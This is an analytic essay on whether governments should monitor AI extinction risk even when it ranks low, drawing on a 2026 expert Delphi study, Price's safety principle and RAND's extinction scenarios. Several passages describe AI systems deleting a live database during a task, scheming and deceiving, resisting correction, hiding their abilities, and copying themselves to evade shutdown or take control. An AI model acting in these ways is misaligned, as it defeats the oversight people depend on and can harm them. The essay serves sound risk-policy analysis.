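# Whether extinction risk from AI deserves policy attention whatever its rank among AI risks

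## The question and how AI risks are ranked

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement on the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction. The signatories called for making the reduction of this risk "a global priority alongside" other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in the field, head the list of signatories in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed. Executives from Microsoft and Google did too, but none from Meta, according to *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on the forum LessWrong.

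The organisers explained in a preamble, part of which appears in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a short text might open up discussion. In *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, Vincent reported a blunter reason from the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, who said the public "deserves to know what the stakes are".

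The phrase "a global priority" leaves room for several priorities, and "alongside" puts extinction from AI next to pandemics and nuclear war without ranking them. The sentence therefore doesn't claim that extinction outranks every other danger, though it is easy to read it that way. The signatories compared extinction only with dangers of that size, so they took no position on how it compares with the discrimination or fraud that AI systems already make possible. The Center went further in the headline of its press release, which put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". Someone could reject that claim about size and still sign the sentence.

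Governments have to make the comparison that the signatories left open. A ministry with a fixed budget and a few dozen specialists already has to deal with discrimination, fraud, privacy loss and unsafe use of AI systems. It also hears warnings about AI-assisted weapons, human extinction, and loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. If the ministry ranks these risks and extinction comes out near the bottom, should it still give extinction any attention? If so, how should it divide its attention between harms that people suffer now and harms that may never occur?

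### Watching, preparing and putting first

People debating these questions often treat three separate claims as one. The first is that governments should watch extinction risk by paying people to measure and study it. The second is that governments should prepare for it by drawing up plans and building the means to prevent it or respond to early signs of it. The third is that governments should put it ahead of other risks when money and staff are short.

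Some of the claims would cost more to act on than others, so they need more evidence. A health ministry can keep a laboratory testing for a disease that has killed nobody in the country for decades. Stockpiling a vaccine costs more, and the case for the laboratory would not justify closing a cancer ward to pay for the vaccine. A government can likewise accept a claim about AI extinction that costs little to act on without committing itself to those that cost more. The signatories of the 2023 statement asked for more than monitoring, since they wrote of "mitigating" the risk, but they did not put it first.

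Standing attention means monitoring, research and low-cost preparation, such as contingency planning, that continue whatever a risk's current rank. Priority means a claim to resources or action ahead of other risks. Much of the public dispute is about priority. Critics who make the distraction argument, for instance, hold that talk of AI extinction draws attention and resources away from present harms. That objection is stronger against a government that moves staff from fraud to extinction risk than against one that hires two analysts to follow the research.

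The names for the risks themselves need the same care:

- Extinction risk is the chance that every human dies, and in the case of AI, that every human dies from causes in which AI plays a decisive part.
- Existential risk is wider. It adds permanent collapse and the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, so a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would count, even with billions of people alive under it.
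- Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm short of extinction, and each study or law draws its own line for "very large".

Two sets of expert estimates show how much the threshold for catastrophe matters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) counted an outcome as catastrophic if it involved, for example, more than 1 million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars of financial loss. An earlier forecasting tournament, which the paper cites for comparison, set the threshold at 800 million deaths. Forecasters in the tournament gave probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, while the experts in the 2026 study put most of the risks they rated above 10%. Some of that gap may reflect real disagreement about AI, but the death thresholds also differed by a factor of 800, so a "10% chance of catastrophe" means very little unless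 the reader knows which threshold was used.

### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

People who argue about AI risk commonly divide it into near-term and long-term. In practice, these labels combine at least four distinctions: when the harm occurs, how capable the AI system has to be, how severe the harm is, and how certain anyone can be about it. They usually assume that near-term harms come from today's systems and are moderate and well documented, while long-term harms come from far more capable systems and are enormous and speculative.

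Many cases break the pattern, and the experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed gave several in their written comments. One attributed between 1,000 and 100,000 additional casualties in the Russia–Ukraine war to AI-enhanced drones. If that is even roughly right, the harm is already severe and doesn't require an exotic system, though the hundredfold range shows how poorly anyone can measure it. Another expert worried about a slow displacement of labour, which most people would class as a present or near-future harm although much of it still lies ahead.

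A third expert gave two examples, at opposite extremes of severity, of an AI system doing something its users never wanted while carrying out a task they had set. In the first, an anecdote that had circulated on social media, a coding agent deleted a table from a company's live database, at a cost of perhaps a few thousand dollars. In the second, which was hypothetical, an AI system with control over laboratory experiments creates a virus while trying to solve a problem, and the virus leaks and kills everyone. A minister who classes the first as near-term and the second as long-term has recorded a difference in severity and certainty, but has learned little about when either could happen.

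Each distinction bears on a different policy decision. The date of a harm affects whether a government can safely wait to act. The capability a harm requires indicates what to measure in the meantime. Severity determines whether anyone can learn from the first occurrence, as regulators do after an aircraft crash. Certainty affects how expensive a measure the evidence can justify. A government that classes extinction as a "long-term" risk may conclude that it has decades, even though it has established only that the date is unknown.

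### Ranking by likelihood and impact

A standard way to compare different kinds of risk is to multiply the estimated likelihood of each by the estimated harm it would do. Risk managers then rank the risks by this product, called the expected loss. Saeri and colleagues trace the practice in AI to two documents. The risk-management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tells organisations to triage risks, because their resources are finite and risks differ in severity. ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, advises them to rank risks by expected loss and allocate effort in proportion to it.

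Ranking risks by expected loss already gives weight to rare disasters, without a special rule for them. In an invented example, a type of fraud has a 90% chance of costing a country 1 billion dollars over five years, an expected loss of 900 million. A failure of the electricity grid has a 1% chance of costing 200 billion, an expected loss of 2 billion. The grid failure ranks higher, even though the fraud is far more likely.

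Ranking by expected loss leaves out how much a government could do about either risk. Suppose 10 million dollars would halve the fraud but cut the chance of grid failure by only a tenth. The money would avert 450 million dollars of expected loss if spent on fraud and 200 million if spent on the grid. The harm averted by the next unit of money or effort is its marginal benefit, which here is greater for fraud even though grid failure ranks higher. Spending in proportion to expected loss, as the ISO standard is said to advise, would send most of the money to the grid, where it does less good.

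Some regulators also set an absolute limit, a level of risk above which they demand action regardless of how the risk ranks against others. Saeri and colleagues, citing the dam-safety guidelines of two US agencies, argue that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Such a limit can justify action on a mid-ranked risk. It is less useful when most of the ranked risks exceed it, and the experts they surveyed put 18 of 24 AI risks at 10% or above.

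### The 2026 Delphi study

That survey is the most systematic attempt so far to rank AI risks against one another. Saeri, Graham and their team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland used the Delphi method, which gathers expert judgement through repeated anonymous questionnaires. After each round, participants see how the others answered and why, and may revise their own answers. Anonymity keeps them from being swayed by who gave an answer. Repetition clears up disagreements caused by misread definitions, so those that remain are more likely to be real.

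The study ran for three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. It drew 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed every round. To qualify, an expert needed two years in a relevant job or three substantive publications. About 45% worked at universities, while nine people came from frontier AI companies and twelve from governments. The researchers took their list of 24 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which had condensed 1,725 documented risks from 74 earlier frameworks. The list ranges from discrimination and loss of privacy to weapons, environmental harm and AI systems that pursue their own goals.

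Experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters varied widely, with 34 for environmental harm, 120 for dangerous capabilities and 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the following five years, from negligible (1) through minor, substantial and severe to catastrophic (5). The researchers described each level for ten kinds of harm, from physical injury to privacy. For example, "substantial" physical harm meant 1 to 99 casualties, and "severe" meant up to 1 million deaths.

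Everyone did this twice. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments keep their existing practices and add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make reasonable, cost-effective efforts. These are the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual, with the probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 in each scenario:

| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Catastrophe, with mitigations |
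|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | between 5% and 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems with abilities such as deception, weapons design or cyber-offence, whether the harm comes from misuse, the system's own behaviour or an accident. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers deliberate attacks using AI. "Competitive dynamics" refers to races between companies or states that lead them to release unsafe systems, and "power centralisation" means AI concentrating wealth and control in a few hands. "False information" means errors that AI systems produce or spread inadvertently, one of the most familiar harms on the list.

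The order within the top five deserves little weight. Three risks tie to two decimal places, only 0.05 points separate first from fifth, and the intervals around the probabilities overlap heavily. The table indicates that the panel did not sharply separate everyday harms from extreme ones, since an ordinary fault of present systems scored almost as high as cyberweapons.

Misalignment is the category closest to the usual stories about extinction. It covers AI systems that act against the goals or values of their designers, their users or people generally, and it is one way loss of control could happen. The experts put its chance of catastrophe at 9% with pragmatic mitigations, 8 percentage points below the implied figure of about 17% under business as usual. The business-as-usual figure is higher than the one for false information, although false information made the top five by severity and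 misalignment did not. With mitigations, environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) both have higher estimates than misalignment.

The 9% and the 17% are averages over people who disagreed sharply. One expert expected that by 2030 AI models would complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours, which would be enough for a misaligned system to sustain an attack on critical infrastructure. Another expected many narrow systems, each optimising something like profit or user engagement, to cause many modest failures rather than a single decisive one. Others thought the scenario implausible with current designs. Saeri and colleagues report that severity ratings diverged most over how much probability to place on catastrophe, and that misalignment was among the risks with more disagreement because there is no historical record on which to base an estimate.

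The panel may also lean towards alarm. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their peers, and that subject experts often assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than practised forecasters do. Nearly four-fifths of the participants who reported their region came from Europe or North America. The researchers rightly describe the percentages as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies.

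Mitigations lowered expected severity for all 24 risks, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. The estimated chance of catastrophe fell most for risks where it had started high, with drops of about 10 percentage points for dangerous capabilities and for competitive dynamics. Saeri and colleagues warn against concluding that governments get the best return from working on those risks, because the experts may have judged them easier to reduce or known of measures already under way, or the figures may have had further to fall. The researchers also deliberately kept their description of "pragmatic mitigations" short, so one expert may have pictured light guidance and another a licensing regime. They did not ask which measures would work or what each would cost. The study therefore ranks risks by perceived danger but gives no firm estimate of marginal benefit, which would be more useful for setting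 budgets.

### Where extinction falls in the ranking

Extinction is not one of the 24 risks. The list consists mostly of causes and conditions, and extinction is an outcome that several of them could produce. The researchers say that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon might belong under either weapons or dangerous capabilities. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) cautions that the categories overlap and the scenarios behind them may interact, so the probabilities cannot be added up to give an overall figure.

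Extinction has no level of its own on the severity scale either. The top level covers anything above about 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and its description for physical harm is ">1 million deaths or existential threat to humanity". This level includes both an economic crash that kills nobody directly and the death of every human being, so an expert who thought a risk's worst case was a crash could give the same answers as one who thought it was extinction. Saeri and colleagues accept that the descriptions may not be equally severe across kinds of harm. They suggest, for instance, that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

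The averaging compresses things further. If $p_k$ is the probability that an expert gives to level $k$, the mean severity is

$$S = 1p_1 + 2p_2 + 3p_3 + 4p_4 + 5p_5.$$

A risk that is certain to do substantial harm, such as 1 to 99 casualties, scores 3. A risk with a 50% chance of negligible harm and a 50% chance of catastrophe also scores 3, since half of 1 plus half of 5 is 3. In expected loss, the second risk is thousands of times worse, because a 50% chance of a million deaths is 500,000 expected deaths. The headline ranking therefore departs from the likelihood-times-impact rule at the severe end of the scale, where extinction would fall. Moving one percentage point of probability from "a million deaths" to "everyone dies" would not change the score.

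The experts also judged only harms up to September 2030. The researchers chose five years because participants could still reason from visible trends, and they thought ten or fifteen years would add much uncertainty without making the results more useful. That is a sensible choice for most purposes, but people who estimate the probability of extinction from AI have often considered the whole century, a period some fifteen times as long. An expert who expected a danger in 2035 would rightly have given it no points, so a risk that scored low here could score high over a longer period.

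The figures also leave unclear how much of each danger comes from AI. When Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, announced the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter, Vasco Grilo, asked whether the probabilities would change much if the question covered every source of risk. If not, he suggested, AI might just have become associated with dangers that existed anyway. One of the study's panellists had similarly asked whether harm meant an absolute amount or the difference from a world without AI. The answer matters a good deal for environmental harm, which has many causes besides data centres. A government comparing the figures for environmental harm and misalignment may be comparing harm from all causes with harm added by AI.

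Even with the scale and the time horizon fixed, the order depends on what the researchers asked. MIT's *Delphi findings*, the project's results page, lets visitors sort the same risks by mean severity or by the share of probability placed on catastrophe, and compare either ranking with a separate one by concern. The concern ranking comes from a simpler question, in which every expert saw all 24 risks and picked up to three that worried them most over the five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, picked by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and large-scale disinformation and influence (22.1%). If the picks had been spread evenly, each risk would have received at most 12.5%, so the top risk received only about twice an even share.

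Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence and misplaced trust in a medical emergency, ranked eighth by concern and twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues offer two explanations. When free to choose, experts may have picked vivid risks outside their own field, or they may have cared about something the severity scale missed. The experts' written comments give some support to the second explanation. One expert said they chose overreliance because it silently erodes human judgement and becomes hard to reverse, and that they deliberately passed over more probable harms that governments and companies would likely bring under control. Another applied nearly the opposite test and picked biased systems, polluted information and AI-driven scams because they were already happening. A ministry would put overreliance near the bottom of its list if it used the severity ranking, but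 in the top third if it asked the same panel what worried them most.

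## The case for watching extinction risk whatever its rank

If a risk ranks twentieth on one list and eighth on another, a ministry has good reason to distrust any single ranking. But the case for monitoring extinction risk continuously doesn't depend on an accurate ranking. Someone can accept that extinction from AI is improbable, and even that it belongs near the bottom of the list, and still argue that a government should pay people to monitor it.

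### Price's principle

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) starts from a principle of ordinary safety work, that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price thinks this is obvious, but that people lose sight of it in public debate because it lacks a slogan like "correlation is not causation", so he offers his title as one. He was responding to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday, and he accused the editors of dismissing a danger of this size without the expertise to do so.

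His main illustration is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Elastic seals in the booster rockets had failed because of the cold. Six months before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals, had predicted a catastrophe. On the eve of the launch, they argued for hours that the forecast temperature made flying too dangerous. Thiokol's managers first recommended a delay, then overruled their engineers after NASA officials objected. NASA's management said it aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. Engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed for the official inquiry put the risk at about 1 in 100. A delay would have done little harm compared with losing a shuttle and its crew, so the managers had reason to wait even if they thought the engineers were probably wrong.

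Price argues that the burden of proof falls on people who want to set aside the concern about extinction, though he grants that there are major figures on both sides. He draws on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who observed that emergency rooms accept many false alarms so as to miss as few heart attacks as possible, while criminal courts let some guilty people go so as to convict few innocent ones. When one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, whoever risks the worse mistake needs stronger evidence.

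The hospital comparison also shows the rule's limits. Doctors keep a patient with chest pain for tests, but they don't operate on every such patient. Price's asymmetry likewise strongly supports watching extinction risk, but it gives rather less support to expensive preparation and very little to putting extinction first, because a government that diverts most of its staff to a false alarm has also made a serious mistake.

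### A threshold for attention

A short calculation makes the rule more precise. Let $p$ be the probability that a disaster happens within some period if the government ignores it, and $L$ the loss if it does. Let $c$ be the cost of paying attention, in the same units as $L$, and $f$ the fraction of the expected loss that this attention removes. On average, attention averts a loss of $p \times f \times L$. It is worthwhile when that exceeds $c$, which means when

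$$p > \frac{c}{f \times L}.$$

The threshold falls as $L$ grows, which is Price's principle. The fraction $f$ has to account for every step from noticing a danger to stopping it. If analysts have a 10% chance of spotting the danger in time, the government has a 10% chance of acting on their report, and the action has a 10% chance of working, then $f$ is one in a thousand.

Counting in lives shows how the quantities relate without putting a money value on survival. Suppose the money for a monitoring programme would save 10 lives if a hospital had it instead, so $c$ is 10. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people. If $f$ is one in a thousand, the programme is worthwhile when the probability of extinction is above 1 in 800,000. If $f$ is one in a million, the probability has to be above 1 in 800. If $f$ is one in a billion, the threshold is 1.25, so even certain extinction wouldn't justify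 the programme.

The last case matters because much of the public argument is about $p$ alone. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) opened by reporting that AI researchers publicly acknowledge a non-zero chance that AI kills off humanity in the next decade, but a chance of one in a trillion is also non-zero. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature on every cause of extinction, concludes that extinction may seem unlikely but nobody can rule it out, and that the subject involves deep uncertainty. Neither statement establishes that the probability exceeds a threshold, unless the threshold is extremely low.

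Price reckons that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and suggests that rate as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that could cause human extinction. This is a demanding standard for how safe AI should be, but it doesn't settle whether a particular monitoring programme is worth its cost, which also depends on $c$ and $f$. Someone could accept Price's standard and still decline to fund the programme because they thought its staff would have nothing useful to do.

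### One attempt and a late start

For most harms, waiting has some value because the first loss shows people what to fix. A bank that loses money to a new kind of fraud changes its checks, and later attempts fail more often. In the formula, $f$ rises after the first loss. After extinction, nobody is left to fix anything, so a government has to achieve whatever $f$ it can beforehand. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that if superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human thinking in nearly every field, does threaten everyone, humanity probably gets only one chance to respond correctly.

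An event that kills nobody at first can also leave no later chance for policy to help. In *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues list an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems among the dangers. If people could never regain control, policy could help only before they lost it, however long the species survived afterwards.

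People may still learn from trial and error. If an AI system evades its operators for an afternoon, for example, the failure can be instructive, provided that somebody collects and studies the report. It is hard to say how well the lesson would apply to a much more capable system, so lesser failures reduce the problem of having only one attempt but do not remove it.

Countermeasures also take time. If a country needs five years to pass a law, train inspectors and build the technical means to halt a dangerous AI project, and the first unmistakable sign of danger comes two years before the danger itself, the country has to start three years before that sign appears. Monitoring could bring the sign forward by a year, and drafting the law and choosing the inspectors in advance could cut two years from the response. With both, the country could wait for the sign and still finish in time. It could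 also reasonably wait if the warning would last twenty years, but nobody knows how long the warning would be.

Several authors have made recommendations on this basis. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls for governments to build the capability to halt dangerous AI activities before they need it. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), published by the US research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues argue for working out emergency protocols for loss of control. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) applies the point to national security, and predicts that some measures that now look unnecessary will seem urgent and obvious in hindsight. That is probably true, but it is hard to know in advance which measures those will be, and a government that funded every one that looked unnecessary would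 soon run out of money. Contingency plans are less vulnerable to this problem than most measures because they cost little if nobody ever uses them.

### Why a low rank does not settle the budget

Suppose a ministry has ranked three risks by expected loss and can afford one more unit of spending. The figures are invented.

| Rank | Expected loss | Loss averted by the next unit | Share of expected loss removed |
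|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| Second | 40 | 0.2 | 0.5% |
| Third | 5 | 3 | 60% |

The unit should go to the third risk, where it averts six times as much loss as it would on the first and fifteen times as much as on the second. The ministry may have already spent heavily on the first two, leaving only difficult and expensive measures, while nobody has yet taken the cheap measures against the third.

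The lowest-ranked risk should still get only part of the budget. If each further unit spent on it averts a third as much as the one before, the second unit averts 1 and the third only about 0.33. The ministry should therefore stop after two units and spend the third on the top-ranked risk, where it still averts 0.5. A case for attention based on marginal benefit is thus usually a case for a small, early budget, which suits monitoring but not a crash programme.

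In the example, spending on the third risk averts the most harm because one unit is assumed to remove 60% of that risk. If the unit removed 0.01%, it would avert 0.0005, and the ministry should spend it elsewhere. Neither the arithmetic nor Price's principle establishes that useful measures against extinction from AI exist. Analysts might follow the research for years without learning anything that changes a decision. A measure could even backfire, which would make $f$ negative. For instance, official warnings about the power of AI could persuade rival states to build it faster.

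A defender of standing attention can answer that the first unit of spending should fund research into how much the next measure would help. If a few researchers could establish whether the fraction of the risk it removes, $f$, is 60% or 0.01%, their finding would guide all later spending and be worth having even if $f$ were the lower figure. I find no comparable argument for starting with a large budget, so this one supports watching better than it supports anything else. It also weakens with time, because many years of research without finding a promising measure would be evidence that $f$ is small.

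A low-ranked risk is also worth watching because ranks go out of date. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?*, published in July 2025, supported its doubts by observing that language models no longer showed the exponential improvement of 2022 and 2023. Models released since then have made large gains. A ministry that had set extinction risk aside because of that observation would have needed someone to notice the change, and it would have had no one to do so if it assigned staff only to high-ranked risks.

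### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examines whether AI could cause human extinction. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Forecasters often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0 and 10%, but his team doubted that such figures were much use for policy. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, instead tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. One convincing scenario would refute it. They asked whether an AI system could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try, and didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

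They looked at three ways AI might cause extinction, starting with nuclear war. Even if an AI system could launch all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, Vermeer writes, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors, because people are too numerous and too spread out. The report concludes that AI has no plausible way to overcome the existing constraints and cause extinction with nuclear weapons.

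Pathogens were harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Communities would also isolate themselves, so an AI system would have to keep finding and killing survivors after the people who ran its power supply and data centres had died. Vermeer still calls a pandemic a plausible extinction threat. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes a more guarded passage from the report, in which the researchers say they could not determine whether the scenario was a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out.

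The third means, malicious geoengineering, came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary climate change would leave people somewhere to live, even if only near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and the researchers accepted that releasing enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable, which they called a true extinction threat. They also said it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in this, so the danger may be real but have little to do with AI.

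Vermeer concludes that extinction would be immensely hard to cause, though not impossible, and that none of the three scenarios could come about by accident. But Vermeer adds that a determined attacker could combine methods, and that a population that had survived one catastrophe would be more vulnerable to the next. Ruling out each method separately therefore doesn't rule out a combination of them.

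The team also concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause extinction in any of the scenarios: extinction as an objective, control over the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep operating without human maintainers.

A monitoring office could track each of these conditions separately as a risk indicator. Vermeer reports that developers have already observed a capacity for scheming and deception, and are trying to make AI more autonomous. On physical control, a separate RAND paper on robotics raises the possibility that a single software update could make millions of robots serve a hostile AI system, and urges policymakers to act before such machines are in wide use. The ability to run without maintainers looks much further off, since it would require power stations, chip factories and repair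 work that need no people.

The need for all four conditions is reassuring, but less so than it may seem. If each had a 10% chance of being met and the four were independent, the chance of all four would be 1 in 10,000. They are unlikely to be independent, because a system clever enough to deceive people for years would probably also be good at gaining control of machinery. In the extreme case, where meeting one condition meant meeting them all, the chance would be 10%. These percentages are invented, and RAND's analysis gives no real ones.

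Vermeer's recommendations do not put AI extinction first. He says that pandemics and nuclear war are more real and tangible concerns to him than "AI doom". He rejects shutting down AI development as a precaution, because people value its benefits highly and the catastrophe is very uncertain. He favours fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent heat-trapping gases and better pandemic surveillance, all of which would lower the risk of extinction from any cause. He also thinks AI-safety research makes sense for people who doubt the extinction argument, because the same practices reduce smaller but more certain harms.

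This last point offers a partial answer to the problem of unproved measures. If a measure also brings a benefit $b$ that has nothing to do with extinction, the threshold becomes

$$p > \frac{c-b}{f \times L}.$$

When $b$ equals $c$, the threshold is zero, and any measure that reduces extinction risk at all is worth taking. This may well be true of pandemic surveillance. But a government could then adopt it because of ordinary epidemics and never assign anyone to think about AI extinction. The case for watching extinction risk specifically depends on work that other programmes would not do, such as tracking RAND's four conditions together.

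### The Existential Risk Observatory's criticism

In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works on threats to human survival, objected to RAND's method. It first complained that the researchers gave no reason why an advanced AI system would limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate. They were trying to predict the choices of something far more intelligent than themselves, and a list of three methods humans can think of proves little about what such a system could do.

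The Observatory's second and more serious complaint is that RAND measured the difficulty of the wrong task. Conquerors rarely kill everyone in a territory. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the population. The Observatory argues that an AI system could take control in the same way, by force or by manipulating what people believe, and could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

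In the comments below the article, a reader defended RAND's choice. The reader said that the researchers had deliberately considered only techniques for causing extinction, that the critics had offered no concrete alternative, and that an AI system would still have a limited set of tools. The reply was that control makes every tool easier to use, because whoever rules a population can order one part of it to act against another.

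The Rotterdam comparison supports only part of the Observatory's case, because it shows that taking control of a country can require very few deaths but not that control leads to extinction. Foreign armies liberated the Netherlands five years later. An AI system that controlled the whole world would face no foreign armies, but it would also need some reason to kill its subjects. RAND's first condition was an explicit objective of causing extinction. According to the summary by Swoboda and colleagues, researchers who worry about misaligned AI mostly have in mind a system that pursues some other goal and, in doing so, acquires resources and resists correction at people's expense. If extinction could follow as a side effect, RAND's first condition is too strict. Neither RAND nor the Observatory shows whether it could, and the Observatory admits that its scenarios are speculative.

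Their disagreement affects what a government should watch for. RAND's account points to the means of killing everyone, while the Observatory considers the decisive event to be loss of control, which could come earlier and look much less dramatic. The two agree on more than the Observatory's title suggests. The Observatory praises the report for concentrating on what AI systems can do, and notes that RAND treated two of the three routes from AI to nuclear war as serious risks. It rejects the "wait and see" approach that it attributes to the researchers. A government can postpone expensive action and still keep watching, so the strength of that criticism depends on what the government does while it waits.

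### Alien invasion and other remote possibilities

A familiar objection to Price's principle is that it applies to too many risks. An alien invasion could also kill everyone, so if the size of the loss is what counts, a government ought to watch for aliens too, along with any other disaster someone can imagine. Price discusses a version of this problem called Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger threatens a harm so vast that even a minute chance of it seems to justify handing over your wallet. In the formula, anyone can push the threshold towards zero by naming a larger $L$.

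Price calls the objection reasonable and gives two answers. His first is that, in practice, people have to rely on the expertise of whoever is raising the alarm. But experts disagree, and while Price advises listening to those who warn of a danger, he doesn't say how much weight to give those who see none. His second answer is that the problem hardly arises for AI, because the probabilities that experts claim are "very far from tiny". That answer depends on those estimates, which critics dispute.

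The formula gives a better answer because it includes $f$. An astronomer who detected an approaching alien fleet could do almost nothing about it, and nobody knows what earlier signs to look for. With $f$ close to zero, the threshold is high again despite the enormous loss. AI is different, whatever one's estimate of doom. Known companies are building the systems, and outsiders can test whether each new version can do more than the last. Governments can also regulate those companies.

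The principle does seem to recommend giving some attention even to aliens when doing so takes almost no resources. This is less absurd than it sounds, because astronomers who already survey the sky for other reasons can report anything odd. But a government can't fund a separate office for every remote disaster. At the 10 lives per programme assumed earlier, a thousand such offices would mean 10,000 lives lost. Someone who proposes a new office should have to name something its staff could observe and something the government could do about it. AI extinction meets the first requirement fairly well, but whether it meets the second depends on the measures that have not yet been shown to be useful.

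### Whether people would have time to intervene

Another objection is that a dangerous AI system, though possible, could not take people by surprise. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* sets out a series of checkpoints on any path to extinction. It argues that a hostile AI system would depend on people for energy, computer chips and data centres until the economy ran entirely by itself, which is a long way off, and that people could reconsider at each step towards that point. Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, tamper-proof computer was "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice such a machine and turn it off, though by 2023 he was warning of existential risk, mainly from misuse.

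Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument with five checkpoints: the decision to build a superintelligence, handing over the resources it needs, full automation of the economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and the chance to shut it down. They have little faith in the last four, because a superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, deceive people, break into networks and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to shut it down. They have more faith in the first, but it works only if people recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and agree to stop. Developers have found it hard to predict what new models will be able to do or to explain how they work. As for agreement, an open letter in 2023 asked AI laboratories to pause the largest training runs for six months, and none did.

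Their reply is strongest against Schmidt's picture of a machine that people can simply switch off. It is weaker as a general rebuttal because they define superintelligence as better than people at nearly everything, including deception and planning, so it would win most contests by definition. Many systems that could escape control would be far less capable. If a system still needs a particular data centre, people can cut its power, provided someone notices in time. The failed pause is also limited evidence, because it shows that companies ignored a request from outsiders when the danger was hypothetical. Companies might behave differently after a serious accident of their own.

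The checkpoints may well exist, but how much they help depends on who is watching them. Suppose there are five, and at each one people have a 50% chance of noticing the danger and acting on it. The chance that the danger passes all five unchecked is $0.5^5$, or about 3%. If nobody has the job of watching and the chance of catching it at each checkpoint is only 5%, the chance that it passes all five rises to $0.95^5$, or about 77%. These numbers are invented, and multiplying them treats the checkpoints as independent, which is optimistic. A lack of staff would affect all five at once, and so would an AI system that was good at hiding its abilities.

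The Noema article describes the checkpoints as red flags that would help people identify when the risk has become pressing and may need priority. That is a reason not to put extinction first today, but governments still need to assign someone to look for the red flags if they are to be of any use. Some checkpoints would be especially easy to miss because they would be reached gradually, without a government ever voting on whether to automate the whole economy. Companies will automate one warehouse or power station at a time, for good commercial reasons, and only someone who adds up the results will see how little still depends on people.

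Watching for danger is not enough, as the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* showed. Qualified people assigned to review the launch decision noticed the danger and, the evening before, argued against launching, but managers with the authority to delay the launch overruled them. Besides analysts, an office that monitors AI would need agreement in advance on which findings call for a response, and an official who has the power to halt a project and must answer the office's warnings.

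## The case for putting extinction risk first

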